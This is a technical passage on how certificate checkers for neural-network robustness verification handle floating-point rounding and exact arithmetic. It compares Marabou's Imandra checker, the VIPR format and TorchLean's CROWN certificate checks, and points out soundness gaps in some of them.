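The order of summation usually doesn't affect whether the computed bounds are valid, because the standard error bound and directed rounding both work for any order. But Revol and Théveny describe a later algorithm by Rump that saves one matrix product by using a sharper error bound, which holds only if A·B and |A|·|B| are summed in the same order. They knew of no BLAS library that guaranteed this. A checker can instead use a larger bound that holds for every order, or a custom routine that computes both products together.

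Strassen's method for fast matrix multiplication subtracts intermediate results even when all the matrix entries are positive, so rounding every operation up may not give an upper bound. The standard rounding-error bound for dot products doesn't cover it either.

Many processors can also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. With 16 significant bits, computing (1 + 2⁻⁹)(1 − 2⁻⁹) − 1 in two steps gives 0, while the fused operation gives the exact answer, −2⁻¹⁸. Fusing is safe for both methods because it only removes a rounding. But it changes the digits, so the checker should test inequalities, since one that requires an exact match with the producer's bounds could reject a valid witness.

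Compilers can undo directed rounding. To enclose 2/3 in an interval, a program divides 2 by 3 with rounding down, then switches the rounding mode and divides again with rounding up. Revol and Théveny cite a GCC bug report in which the optimiser treats the second division as a repeat of the first and reuses its result. Both ends of the interval then lie below 2/3. Compiler options meant to prevent this may slow the whole program and don't always work.

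Libraries may also ignore or reset the rounding mode. When Revol and Théveny wrote, the OpenCL standard for parallel programming required only rounding to nearest, and MATLAB could reset the mode after certain function calls. It was often unclear whether a new thread would inherit the mode. *An a posteriori verification method for generalized real-symmetric eigenvalue problems* (2019) points out that on a cluster, the step that adds partial results from different machines must also use the chosen rounding mode.

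Revol and Théveny therefore recommend error bounds that hold in every rounding mode. Replacing u with 2u is enough, and in the example it raises the double-precision error bound only from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such bounds seem the better default for a small checker, since they remove the rounding mode from the trusted computing base and the extra looseness rarely matters in double precision. Directed rounding is worth using when margins are very small or the sums involve heavy cancellation.

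Overflow invalidates the error formula. Murray proves that a dot product does not overflow if the largest single product and the sum of absolute values plus its rounding allowance are both below the largest finite number. With directed rounding, an upper bound that overflows becomes infinity, which is still a valid upper bound. However, subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and every ordered comparison with NaN is false. A checker that rejects when the margin is at most 0 and otherwise accepts would therefore accept NaN, so the checker must accept only when "margin > 0" is true.

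Products too close to zero for the normal floating-point range need a small extra term in the error bound. In double precision, this term is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ per product, before accounting for later roundings. Systems that replace these tiny results with zero require a larger constant.

Graphics processors avoid one of these problems because CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, specifies the rounding direction in each instruction rather than globally. But their fastest matrix units generally don't let programs choose the rounding direction at low precision, and may not round each addition as the IEEE standard prescribes. A checker that uses these units must either have an error bound for that particular hardware or split the numbers into pieces short enough for the units to multiply and add without rounding.

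### DeepPoly, GPUPoly and what followed

Some verifiers already take these precautions, including DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. GPUPoly, its successor for GPUs, is part of the same verification framework, ERAN.

GPUPoly, described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020), replaces every coefficient with an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. This ruled out standard BLAS libraries, so the developers built their own matrix multiplication around a custom multiply-add operation. GPUPoly also widens its sums to cover rounding in the deployed network. Ensuring soundness doubled the memory GPUPoly needed and more than doubled the number of floating-point operations.

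GPUPoly was still fast despite this overhead. On a digit classifier with six layers of 500 neurons, its median time per image was 9 milliseconds, while DeepPoly, which is equally precise, took 8.3 seconds on a CPU. CROWN-IBP, which ignores rounding, took 0.13 milliseconds but proved none of the 9,844 images robust, while GPUPoly proved 7,291. GPUPoly was slower than CROWN-IBP partly because its analysis is more precise, so the difference in their times doesn't isolate the overhead of soundness.

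Murray found a different drawback in 2026 when testing GPUPoly on five image classifiers in single precision. On four of them, GPUPoly could prove almost nothing because its allowance for rounding used up the margins. Even with a reduced allowance, on three of the models it lost most of the results it would have had in real arithmetic. The error formula predicts this failure for long sums in single precision. A checker can avoid most of this loss by working in double precision and handling the deployed network's rounding separately.

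Murray's own certifier uses a simpler test. It multiplies a bound on how fast the margin can change with the input by the allowed distance, and compares the product with the margin at one input. This bound depends on the matrices' spectral norms, the largest factors by which they can lengthen a vector. Murray computes upper bounds on these norms in double precision while tracking the rounding error, and proves that the result is never too low. The method is orders of magnitude faster than the version in exact rational arithmetic that it replaces.

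*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes another approach, in which an interval constraint solver with directed rounding does the verification itself.

### Machine-checked proofs about the arithmetic

A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm the rounding arguments. The main foundation is Flocq, a library for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Flocq contains proofs of theorems about rounding for a general class of number formats, and verified versions of the basic operations. CoqInterval builds verified interval arithmetic on Flocq. It can also use the processor's double-precision operations for speed, but then it relies on axioms stating that the processor rounds correctly.

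LAProof, a Rocq library, contains a machine-checked error bound for dot products. Murray builds on it to prove the overflow test and the certifier's main theorem. These proofs cover rounding to nearest and one fixed order of summation, so the extensions to other orders and rounding modes are proved only on paper. Murray tested a separate Python implementation, which has no formal proof.

Lean gained a comparable library in September 2026. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) proves that rounding to nearest changes a number by at most half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. It also proves that addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root with directed rounding enclose the exact result, even when a bound overflows to infinity. Other theorems cover fused multiply-add. These are the facts a checker needs for each step, but its developer must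 still combine them into a proof about the whole calculation.

Part of FloatLib is split into a producer and a checker. For some wide formats, a fast routine computes a candidate quotient q and remainder r for dividing n by d. FloatLib accepts them only if qd + r equals n, scaled by a power of two, and r is less than d. Otherwise, it uses a slower routine with its own proof. The developers compared their binary arithmetic with the test program TestFloat in more than 102 million cases and found no differences.

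The proofs cover FloatLib's software arithmetic but not the processor's floating-point instructions, and a compiled program still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. FloatLib can call the hardware operations, but without the same guarantee. Its fast routines for exponentials and logarithms in binary formats are only approximations, so a checker for sigmoid or softmax layers should use the library's separate, proved enclosures.

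The software arithmetic is also slow. An addition in single precision takes 138.6 nanoseconds, compared with 34.1 for MPFR, a C library for high-precision arithmetic. In double precision it takes 312.8 nanoseconds. If directed additions take equally long, one backward pass through the network with seven layers of 250 neurons needs about 0.2 seconds for its additions in one rounding direction. The additions alone would take about five and a half minutes if full backward passes were used to justify all the intermediate bounds.

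## Exact rational arithmetic in the checker

A checker can also avoid rounding. Every finite floating-point weight is a dyadic rational, an integer divided by a power of two, and sums and products of dyadic rationals are also dyadic. A checker that never divides can therefore do all its arithmetic with integers.

### Whole numbers and shifts

To add k/2ᵃ and m/2ᵇ, where a is at most b, the checker shifts k left by b − a binary places, adds m and keeps the denominator 2ᵇ. To multiply them, it multiplies k by m and adds the exponents. Only division can produce a number that is not a dyadic rational, such as 2/3, and the line test for CROWN-style witnesses does not use division.

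Suppose the producer sends each upper line in the example network with slope 85/128 and intercept 86/128. The checker multiplies everything by 128. At z = −1 it tests −85 + 86 ≥ 0, and at z = 2 it tests 170 + 86 ≥ 256. Both hold, the second with equality. The backward pass then gives 128 f ≥ 191 − 170 x1 ≥ 21, so f is at least 21/128, or about 0.164. The slope 2/3 would have given a lower bound of 1/6, or about 0.167.

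Property files give limits in decimal, and a number such as 0.1 is not dyadic. The checker can round the input box outward to dyadic limits, since a proof for the slightly larger box also covers the original.

General fractions are harder to handle than dyadic numbers because adding them can multiply their denominators, as in 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 71/105. A sum of 1,000 fractions whose 44-bit denominators share no factors can have a denominator of 44,000 bits, while a sum of 1,000 dyadic numbers with 44 fractional bits still needs only 44 fractional bits. A program must also repeatedly compute and cancel greatest common divisors to keep general fractions short.

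Gokavarapu reduces this work by rewriting each inequality with whole numbers, first multiplying it by a common denominator and then dividing it by the greatest common divisor of its coefficients. Both factors must be positive. The upper lines in the earlier table of dual multipliers already have this form, as in 3 h1 − 2 x1 − x2 ≤ 3. This works well for a few constraints, but in a deep network each unstable neuron has its own denominator u − l, and a backward pass multiplies these denominators together from layer to layer.

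### How fast the numbers grow

Dyadic numbers also grow in a backward pass. Suppose every weight is a multiple of 2⁻⁴⁴ with absolute value below 1, so it fits a 44-bit fixed-point form. A single-precision weight with absolute value below 1 meets this condition if it is zero or its absolute value is at least 2⁻²¹, about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

With layers of 1,000 neurons, each new coefficient is a sum of 1,000 products. Multiplying by a weight adds up to 44 bits to a coefficient, and adding the products can make the result 1,000 times as large, which takes another 10 bits. Each layer can therefore add about 54 bits, and ten layers can add about 540.

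The slopes also add bits. After ten layers, the total is 620 bits if each slope has 8 bits, and 1,070 if the producer sends slopes with all 53 bits of double precision.

A 540-bit number fills nine 64-bit machine words, so multiplying it by a weight takes nine machine multiplications instead of one. After ten layers, the weights alone give the coefficients 440 fractional bits, but only about ten are needed to distinguish a margin of 0.001 from zero.

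### Shortening the coefficients

The checker can discard the extra bits and pay for them immediately. Suppose the pass has established f ≥ aᵀy + d, where y lists the outputs of an earlier layer or the network's inputs, and each yᵢ lies between known limits lᵢ and uᵢ. Let a′ be any vector of shorter numbers close to a. Then

aᵀy = a′ᵀy + (a − a′)ᵀy ≥ a′ᵀy − Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| · max(|lᵢ|, |uᵢ|),

because no yᵢ is larger in size than max(|lᵢ|, |uᵢ|). The checker continues with a′ in place of a and subtracts the sum from the constant d. This is the residual correction again, applied to an error that the checker makes on purpose.

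The correction for rounding is small. If the checker rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of 2⁻⁴⁰, the error per coefficient is at most 2⁻⁴¹. With 1,000 neurons per layer and outputs of at most 100, the correction is less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ per layer and less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ over ten layers. Later steps do not amplify it, because the checker includes it directly in the constant term.

The numbers now stay short at any network depth. If the coefficients are below 2¹⁰ in magnitude, each takes 50 bits after shortening. Multiplying by an 8-bit slope and a 44-bit weight, then summing 1,000 terms, brings this to 112 bits, which fits in a signed 128-bit integer. The checker has to test that the coefficients are this small or use an arbitrary-precision integer library.

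The formula's correction is slightly larger than necessary because it ignores the sign of each error, which the exact loss formula of Steffy and Wolter takes into account. ReLU outputs are never negative, so rounding their coefficients down requires no correction.

In the example, the pass ends with f ≥ 191/128 − (85/64) x1. Replacing 85/64 with the shorter 21/16 changes the coefficient by 1/64, and |x1| ≤ 1, so lowering the constant by 1/64, to 189/128, keeps the inequality valid. The bound is still 21/128. Rounding up to 43/32 lowers the constant by the same amount but also makes the coefficient larger, so the bound falls to 17/128. When a variable's limits are symmetric around zero, as here, the checker should round its coefficient towards zero.

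### Short numbers from the producer

A producer can keep the witness short from the start by allowing only a few fractional bits for the slope and then picking the smallest valid intercept. The table shows the results for the example.

| Fractional bits in the slope | Slope | Intercept | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 21/32 | 11/16 | 5/32 ≈ 0.156 |
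| 7 | 85/128 | 43/64 | 21/128 ≈ 0.164 |

Three bits are enough to prove the property. All these slopes are below 2/3. A slope that is too low by ε lowers the bound by ε, while a slope that is too high by ε lowers it by 5ε. With four bits, rounding up to 11/16 would give a bound of only 1/16, worse than the bound from the three-bit slope. The better rounding direction varies between neurons, so a producer should try both if the margin is small.

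Intermediate bounds can be short too, as long as the producer rounds l down and u up. This also keeps the intercepts short, because each intercept is one of these bounds multiplied by a slope or by 1 minus a slope.

*VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (Szeider, 2026) describes a producer that converts floating-point dual multipliers from the commercial solver Gurobi into short fractions. For each multiplier, it uses continued fractions to find the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 10⁶. It then adds up the constraints exactly, repairs any leftover coefficient with that variable's bound, and tests the result. If the test fails, it raises the denominator limit tenfold and tries again, up to 10¹⁸. The initial limit of 10⁶ was enough in the vast majority of cases.

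Continued fractions can recover 1/3 from 0.333333333, whereas converting the double-precision number directly gives a denominator of 2⁵⁴. They suit proofs that combine a few constraints. For sums over thousands of neurons, multipliers that share a power-of-two denominator are probably better, because the checker then doesn't have to compute greatest common divisors. In the example, a multiplier of 85/256 for each upper line gives the bound 21/128 again.

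### The Imandra checker for Marabou

The most complete exact checker for neural network proofs so far reads the Farkas vectors and case trees that Marabou exports. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes the version presented in 2025. Imandra is both a programming language, based on a subset of OCaml, and a theorem prover, so the proof of the checker's correctness is about the same program that runs. The checker computes with real numbers of unlimited precision.

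The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment of values satisfies the equations, the bounds and the ReLU constraints of the query. The proof has three parts:

1. **Leaves.** A leaf with a valid Farkas vector has no solution. This is one direction of the Farkas lemma, and the only one a checker needs. With its supporting lemmas, it takes nearly 200 lines.
2. **Splits.** Every solution of a parent case is also a solution of at least one of its two children. The checker accepts splits on the sign of a ReLU neuron and splits of any single variable at a constant.
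3. **The whole tree.** Induction on the tree combines these two facts.

The checker must also make sure that each ReLU split corresponds to a neuron in the original query. Otherwise, a faulty tree could split on three unrelated variables, and the two cases might not cover every possibility.

The machine-checked proof is more reliable here than the printed version. The paper's lemma about ReLU splits sets the upper limit of z to 0 in the active case, which would exclude every input with z > 0. The program and the proof printed below the lemma both correctly set the lower limit to 0.

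The theorem does not cover the lemmas that Marabou derives from the ReLU function. The developers have implemented checks for these lemmas in Imandra but have not yet proved the checks correct, and they switched the lemmas off for their tests. They consider the lemmas essential for larger networks. Marabou also produces no proofs for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, so the checker can't handle those.

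Desmartin and colleagues compared the checker with Marabou's original C++ checker on two sets of small networks, excluding proofs of 5 megabytes or more. Both accepted every remaining proof.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Proofs | Verification | C++ check | Imandra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

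The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as verification. It took about 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the first benchmark and about 900 times as long on the second. Its developers suspect that exact arithmetic and linked lists both slow it down. Linked lists make proofs about the program easier, but the checker has to store and step through every zero in a sparse vector. The developers didn't measure the two effects separately. The lists probably account for much of the slowdown, because exact C++ checkers for integer programming are much faster.

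Another way to speed up checking is to prove the checker correct in a theorem prover and then compile it. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) does this for a checker of rounding-error bounds that was also slow when run inside the provers. It translates the HOL4 version into CakeML, a language with a formally verified compiler and exact fractions of any length. Compilation takes about 90 minutes but is needed only once. The code that reads the input files remains unverified.

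### The VIPR format

Integer programming has had a general format for exact witnesses since 2016, when Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, introduced VIPR. A VIPR file contains the problem followed by a list of statements, and each statement must follow from earlier ones by one of four rules:

- **Linear combination** adds up inequalities with suitable multipliers.
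- **Rounding** tightens the constant when the other side is always a whole number.
- **Assumption** introduces one side of a case split.
- **Unsplitting** removes a pair of assumptions once both cases have led to the same conclusion.

The checker computes which assumptions each statement depends on, and the last statement must depend on none. This replaces the tree with a flat list that the checker reads from top to bottom. Each line can also specify the last line that uses it, so the checker can delete it from memory after that.

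A VIPR file can contain a proof that 3.2 − h1 − h2 is positive on the example network. The ReLU of neuron 1 satisfies h1 ≤ 2 p1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 1 − p1, and the same inequalities hold for neuron 2 with index 2 in place of 1, where p1 and p2 are as in the section on cutting planes.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 ≤ 0 | assumption | 1 |
| 2 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 | h1 ≤ 2 p1, h2 ≤ 2 p2, p2 ≤ 1, line 1 | 1 |
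| 3 | p1 ≥ 1 | assumption | 3 |
| 4 | p2 ≤ 0 | assumption | 4 |
| 5 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 | h1 ≤ 2 p1, h2 ≤ 2 p2, p1 ≤ 1, line 4 | 4 |
| 6 | p2 ≥ 1 | assumption | 6 |
| 7 | h1 + h2 ≤ 3 | h1 ≤ z1 + 1 − p1, h2 ≤ z2 + 1 − p2, x1 ≤ 1, lines 3 and 6 | 3, 6 |
| 8 | h1 + h2 ≤ 3 | unsplit lines 5 and 7 | 3 |
| 9 | h1 + h2 ≤ 3 | unsplit lines 2 and 8 | none |

Unsplitting requires two cases bounded at neighbouring whole numbers, such as p1 ≤ 0 and p1 ≥ 1. A proof that splits the input box at x1 = 0 does not fit the format directly, because x1 is a real number.

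A VIPR checker also takes the problem in the file as given. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that implementation errors may make this problem differ from the one the user meant. For a neural network, the constants 2 and 1 in the ReLU constraints come from intermediate bounds. If those bounds are false, a VIPR proof could still pass every test.

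Several programs check VIPR files. The original, viprchk, is written in C++ and uses the GMP library for exact fractions. Hojny and colleagues mention another that is formally verified in HOL4 and available through CakeML. Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, translate a VIPR file into a logical formula that a general-purpose solver can test, and use the verification tool Why3 to prove that the translation is faithful. According to Szeider, this work uncovered ambiguities in the format's specification.

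Some files must be completed before they can be checked. SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode* explains that the solver's files are incomplete if it used cutting planes, which it does by default. A separate program, viprcomp, fills in the missing parts. SCIP also simplifies the problem before the search but writes no VIPR proof of that step, so the file covers only the simplified problem.

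### What exact solving and checking cost

*A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (Eifler and Gleixner, 2021) repeated Cheung and colleagues' measurements with a faster exact solver. Both studies used the same collection of easy and numerically difficult problems. The table covers the problems that the solver finished both with and without writing a witness.

| Study and problems | Solving only | Solving and writing the witness | Checking |
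|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, 39 easy | 23.2 s | 48.0 s | 11.5 s |
| Cheung and colleagues, 13 difficult | 22.9 s | 40.7 s | 5.3 s |
| Eifler and Gleixner, 53 easy | 32.6 s | 65.6 s | 0.9 s |
| Eifler and Gleixner, 21 difficult | 41.6 s | 63.0 s | 0.5 s |

Checking took far less time than solving in both studies, even though the checker used exact fractions throughout. The checker's apparent improvement between the studies may not be real. Both studies report shifted geometric means, which add a constant to every time before averaging, but the constant was 10 seconds in the first study and 0.001 seconds in the second. The smaller constant gives very quick checks much more influence on the mean.

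Writing the witness took longer, at 50% to 100% of the solving time. This is partly because the residual correction normally computes only a safe bound, so the solver has to compute the exact multipliers behind that bound afterwards. A CROWN-style producer would avoid most of this work because it already has the slopes.

The witnesses also exposed an error in the older exact solver. The solver had correctly reported that a problem called x_4 has no solution, but its proof was wrong, so comparing final answers could not have revealed the error.

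File size is often the tighter limit. Cheung and colleagues report that witnesses for the easy problems in their table averaged 77 megabytes, which fell to 34 after a program removed statements that the conclusion doesn't need. In the most extreme case, a 10-gigabyte witness shrank to 8 kilobytes. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) divides a problem whose single witness would have exceeded a terabyte into 38 parts, with witnesses totaling 14 gigabytes. The division itself has no machine-checkable proof yet.

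Szeider shows that a witness's size depends as much on the program that produces it as on the problem. On 69 generated problems, the witnesses that Szeider's program built from Gurobi's answers were on average 14.4 times smaller than those from SCIP's exact mode. About half of this reduction came from fewer statements and half from shorter ones. The advantage shrank as the constraints became denser, which suggests it would be smaller for fully connected networks. On 223 standard benchmark problems, Szeider's program solved 21 and SCIP solved 33, with only seven in common.

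### Exact or outward-rounded

Outward-rounded arithmetic is faster, but shortening narrows the gap. Double-precision arithmetic is exact on whole numbers up to 2⁵³, so a fast matrix library can compute exact products if the checker splits the numbers into small enough pieces. With the sizes above, it can split each 44-bit weight into two pieces of 22 bits and each 58-bit product of a coefficient and a slope into three pieces of at most 21 bits. A product of two pieces then has at most 43 bits, and a sum of 1,000 such products has at most 53. One exact matrix product therefore takes six ordinary ones, plus some shifting and adding, compared with three for the midpoint-radius method. Because nothing is rounded, the result doesn't depend on the rounding mode, the order of summation or the use of fused operations. The library must still use ordinary matrix multiplication, since Strassen's method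 could create intermediate sums above 2⁵³.

For a single witness on a network of moderate size, the checker can use plain integer loops instead of a matrix library. The trusted code is then very simple and does not depend on compiler options or the processor's floating-point behaviour, which caused most of the pitfalls in the previous section. When the coefficients stay short, 128-bit integers are enough, so the checker does not need a library such as GMP, which would add a large, heavily optimised program to the trusted computing base.

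Exact arithmetic also makes a formal proof much easier. The proof of the Imandra checker is essentially the textbook argument about adding inequalities, with no reasoning about rounding. A proof about a floating-point checker needs the same argument and also a theorem that bounds the error of every sum, like the one Murray took from LAProof.

Exact and rounded checks are most likely to disagree when the quantity being tested is close to zero. Tight upper lines meet the ReLU exactly at l or u, so the line test is often an equality such as 256 ≥ 256. An exact checker accepts it, but a checker that rounds the left side down may reject a valid line unless the producer raises the intercept slightly. Rounding can also make a checker reject a valid final margin, but exact arithmetic cannot tighten a bound that is loose because of the witness's own coefficients. With the two-bit slope in the table,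 the bound is exactly 0, and an exact checker correctly rejects it.

A checker can combine floating-point and exact arithmetic. To test whether a solution satisfies a constraint, Eifler and Gleixner first compute in floating point with a bound on the rounding error, and switch to exact arithmetic only if the error could change the answer. They found that most constraints either hold with equality, where only exact arithmetic can decide, or are satisfied or violated by more than the error bound. For a neural network, this would mean exact line tests and a floating-point backward pass, with an exact pass only for very small margins. The disadvantage is that both versions then belong to the trusted code. Hoen and Gleixner suggest a similar approach for producing witnesses, in which a floating-point solver produces a partial witness and an exact solver re-examines only the cases that the floating-point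 solver wrongly discarded.

Activations with irrational values need more than exact arithmetic. At z = 0.5, the false upper line for the sigmoid in the earlier example has the value 0.6224, while the curve has the value 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)). The terms of the series e^(−0.5) = 1 − 1/2 + 1/8 − 1/48 + … shrink and alternate in sign, so its partial sums are alternately above and below the true value. The first seven terms add up to slightly more than e^(−0.5), and their sum rounds up to 0.606533. Since 0.6224 × 1.606533 is less than 1, the line is below the curve and the checker rejects it. To keep such series short and dyadic, the checker has to round terms such as 1/48 outward, which brings back interval arithmetic, although with whole numbers and adjustable precision.

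## TorchLean, a checker for CROWN certificates in a proof assistant

The Imandra checker reads Marabou's Farkas vectors. The closest equivalent for CROWN-style verifiers is TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in the proof assistant Lean. They treat α,β-CROWN as an untrusted producer of certificates and write the checker in Lean, where they can also prove theorems about it.

TorchLean represents a network as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as a linear layer or a ReLU, and takes inputs only from lower-numbered nodes. The theorems are about the same graph that Lean uses to run the network.

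### What the witness contains

The file format, documented in TorchLean's *CROWNNodeCert*, has up to four entries for each node:

- an interval box
- a lower and an upper linear bound, both written as functions of the network's inputs
- α slopes for the lower lines of unstable neurons (optional)
- phase values, which mark a neuron as inactive (−1), undecided (0) or active (1) (optional, in the α,β version)

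For the example network, with both slopes equal to 1, the entries are:

| Quantity | Interval box | Lower linear bound | Upper linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | −1 to 2 | x1 + 0.5 x2 + 0.5 | the same |
| h1 | 0 to 2 | x1 + 0.5 x2 + 0.5 | (2/3) x1 + (1/3) x2 + 1 |
| f | −0.5 to 3.5 | 3/2 − (4/3) x1 | 5/2 − 2 x1 |

The entries for z2 and h2 are the same except for the sign of x2. The lower bound on f is at least 1/6 on the whole box, as before.

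The checker goes through the nodes in order. At each node, it takes the parents' linear bounds from the witness, recomputes the node's own bounds and compares them with the claimed ones. For a linear layer, it combines positive weights with the parents' lower bounds and negative weights with their upper bounds to get the new lower bound. For a ReLU, it uses the upper line through (l, 0) and (u, u) and the lower line αz. If the witness has no slopes, the rule in TorchLean's *α-CROWN transfer step (graph dialect)* sets α to 1 when u is greater than −l and to 0 otherwise.

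This forward calculation can give looser bounds than CROWN's backward pass once there is a second hidden layer. Suppose two neurons in that layer compute h1 + 1 and h1, and the margin is the first minus the second. The margin is always 1, and a backward pass proves this because h1 cancels. The forward rule uses neuron 1's lower line for one term and its upper line for the other, so no choice of slope gives a lower bound above 1/3. If a producer exported the backward pass's bound of 1, the checker would reject the witness.

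Certificates in this format are also large. In the network with 784 inputs and seven layers of 250 neurons, each hidden neuron needs 3,140 numbers, because its pre-activation and its output each have two linear bounds, and each bound has 784 coefficients and one constant. The whole certificate has about 5.5 million numbers, nearly ten times as many as the network has weights. Recomputing the bounds from the second layer on takes about 590 million multiply-adds, roughly a thousand times as many as one backward pass from the margin.

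### One-sided comparison or matching

George and colleagues describe two rules for comparing a claimed bound with the recomputed one. For interval boxes, the claimed box may be wider than the recomputed box but not narrower. For the α,β-CROWN format, the two bounds must match after the checker rounds both to a fixed grid of floating-point values. The program documented in TorchLean instead accepts linear bounds that agree with its own within a tolerance.

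The table shows how the rules would treat a claimed lower limit when the recomputed value is 1/6, or about 0.1667. The grid spacing and the tolerance are both 0.001, much coarser than a real checker would use.

| Claimed lower limit | One-sided | Match on the grid | Match within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1500 | accept | reject | reject |
| 0.1664 | accept | reject | accept |
| 0.1671 | reject | accept | accept |
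| 0.1676 | reject | reject | accept |

Only the one-sided rule is right in every row. The first two claims follow from the recomputed bound and the last two don't.

Errors within the tolerance can also add up, because the checker computes each node from the claimed bounds of its parents. If the tolerance is τ, a producer could lower the constants in the upper bounds on z1, z2, h1 and h2 by τ at each step and raise the constant in the lower bound on f by τ. Every comparison would pass, and the bound on f would be too high by 13τ/3. In a deep network, large weights could amplify the error much more.

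Matching is a good test of whether two programs implement the same algorithm, but it has little purpose in checking a witness, because the checker has already computed the bounds it compares against. The checker could ignore the claimed linear bounds, pass its own to the next node, and need only the slopes from the producer. This would remove the need for a tolerance and make the file much smaller.

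A one-sided rule for linear bounds has to show that the claimed lower bound stays below the recomputed one on the whole input box, which it can't do by comparing coefficients one by one. For example, 1.49 − 1.34 x1 is a valid replacement for 3/2 − (4/3) x1, because the difference is 0.01 + x1/150, which is positive for every x1 between −1 and 1.

### What the theorems state and assume

The main theorem about interval boxes, in TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect*, has four main assumptions:

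1. Every node's parents have lower numbers.
2. Every operation is on a supported list.
3. The input lies in the input box.
4. Every box in the witness equals exactly what the interval rule computes from the parents' boxes.

The theorem's conclusion is that the true value at every node lies in that node's box. The proof is by induction over the nodes, like the layer-by-layer argument for intermediate bounds. The supported operations include linear layers, elementwise arithmetic, ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, sine and cosine, but not convolutions.

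The corresponding theorem for linear bounds, in TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)*, applies to any rule that computes a node's bounds from those of its parents. It assumes that the rule is sound, so it doesn't prove anything about CROWN by itself. TorchLean's *Verification* guide names two more theorems that prove this assumption, one for the α-CROWN rule and one for the version with phase values. The CROWN rule handles linear layers, ReLU, sums and reshaping. For any other operation, it uses the node's interval box as a pair of constant bounds, so the result depends on that box being correct.

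The fourth assumption requires equality, so neither a one-sided check nor a match within a tolerance satisfies it directly. A one-sided version should be easy to prove, since a correct box stays correct when widened. A version that allows a tolerance would need an extra error term in its conclusion.

### Phase values and split constraints

TorchLean uses β for a neuron's phase value, whereas *Beta-CROWN* uses it for the multiplier on a split constraint. TorchLean's certificate format has no field for that multiplier. The checker accepts the phase "active" only if the neuron's interval box has lower bound l ≥ 0, and "inactive" only if it has upper bound u ≤ 0. The ordinary rule already treats the neuron as exactly linear in those cases, so an accepted phase value never tightens a bound.

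This works for input splits. If a producer restricts the example's box to x1 ≥ 0, interval arithmetic gives both neurons the range from 0 to 2, and the checker accepts both as active.

A neuron split, by contrast, doesn't shrink the input box. In the leaf z1 ≤ 0, interval arithmetic over the whole box still gives z1 the range from −1 to 2, so the checker rejects the label "inactive". The three-leaf proof from the section on branch and bound therefore doesn't fit the format if the boxes come from interval arithmetic.

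A producer could instead write the box −1 to 0 for z1 in that leaf. TorchLean's documentation of the phase rule, *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)*, describes the interval boxes as "trusted-for-this-theorem", and the documented CROWN check compares only the linear bounds. The check would accept the new box, but it would also accept the false range from −1 to 1 that seemed to prove the property for the constant 2.9 in the section on intermediate bounds.

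TorchLean's separate checker for interval boxes would catch this error if the user ran it on the same boxes. But it would also reject the tighter boxes that α-CROWN computes with backward passes, because they don't match the interval rule. A sound version for neuron splits would need a witness for each box, including the multipliers on the split constraints.

### The leaf checker

George and colleagues also describe witnesses for branch and bound, in which the checker tests that the leaves cover the input region and that each leaf's bound is sound. The format documented in TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, version 0.1, does much less. For each leaf, α,β-CROWN exports the input box, its computed lower bounds and the thresholds they must exceed. Lean then checks that:

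- the arrays have consistent lengths
- each leaf's box lies inside the root box
- at least one lower bound in each verified leaf is above its threshold

The file contains neither the network's weights nor any slopes, so Lean can't recompute the lower bounds. The developers say that they still trust the solver for these bounds.

The listed checks also don't establish coverage. The exporter computes the root box from the smallest and largest coordinates of the exported leaves, so a missing leaf can shrink the root box without causing an error. With the constant 2.9, a file could contain only the half of the example's box where x1 ≤ 0. The margin on that half is at least 1.4, and every check would pass, although the property fails at (1, 0). To prevent this, the checker would have to take the root box from the property file and check that the leaves cover it.

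### Proofs about real numbers, runs in double precision

The theorems are about real numbers, but the CROWN checker stores every number as a Float, Lean's double-precision type. George and colleagues also used Float for their competition-style runs. Float operations run as ordinary machine code, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, can't reason about them.

The checker computes the slope u/(u − l) with an ordinary division, so rounding can put its upper line slightly below the ReLU, as in the first section. Neither the theorem nor the comparison rule accounts for this error.

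TorchLean also includes more careful arithmetic through IEEE32Exec, a model of single precision written in Lean. George and colleagues prove that its basic operations return the exact result correctly rounded, as long as no value overflows or becomes NaN. They use it to build interval operations with outward rounding, and prove that each one encloses the true result. But the theorem that would connect a complete CROWN check in this arithmetic to the result about real numbers is still missing, and TorchLean marks that part "statement only".

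Speed is a likely reason for using Float. In an experiment on neural controllers, one stage that searches for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in Lean with IEEE32Exec. That stage is not a witness check, but a similar slowdown, about 80,000-fold, would make most witness checks impractical.

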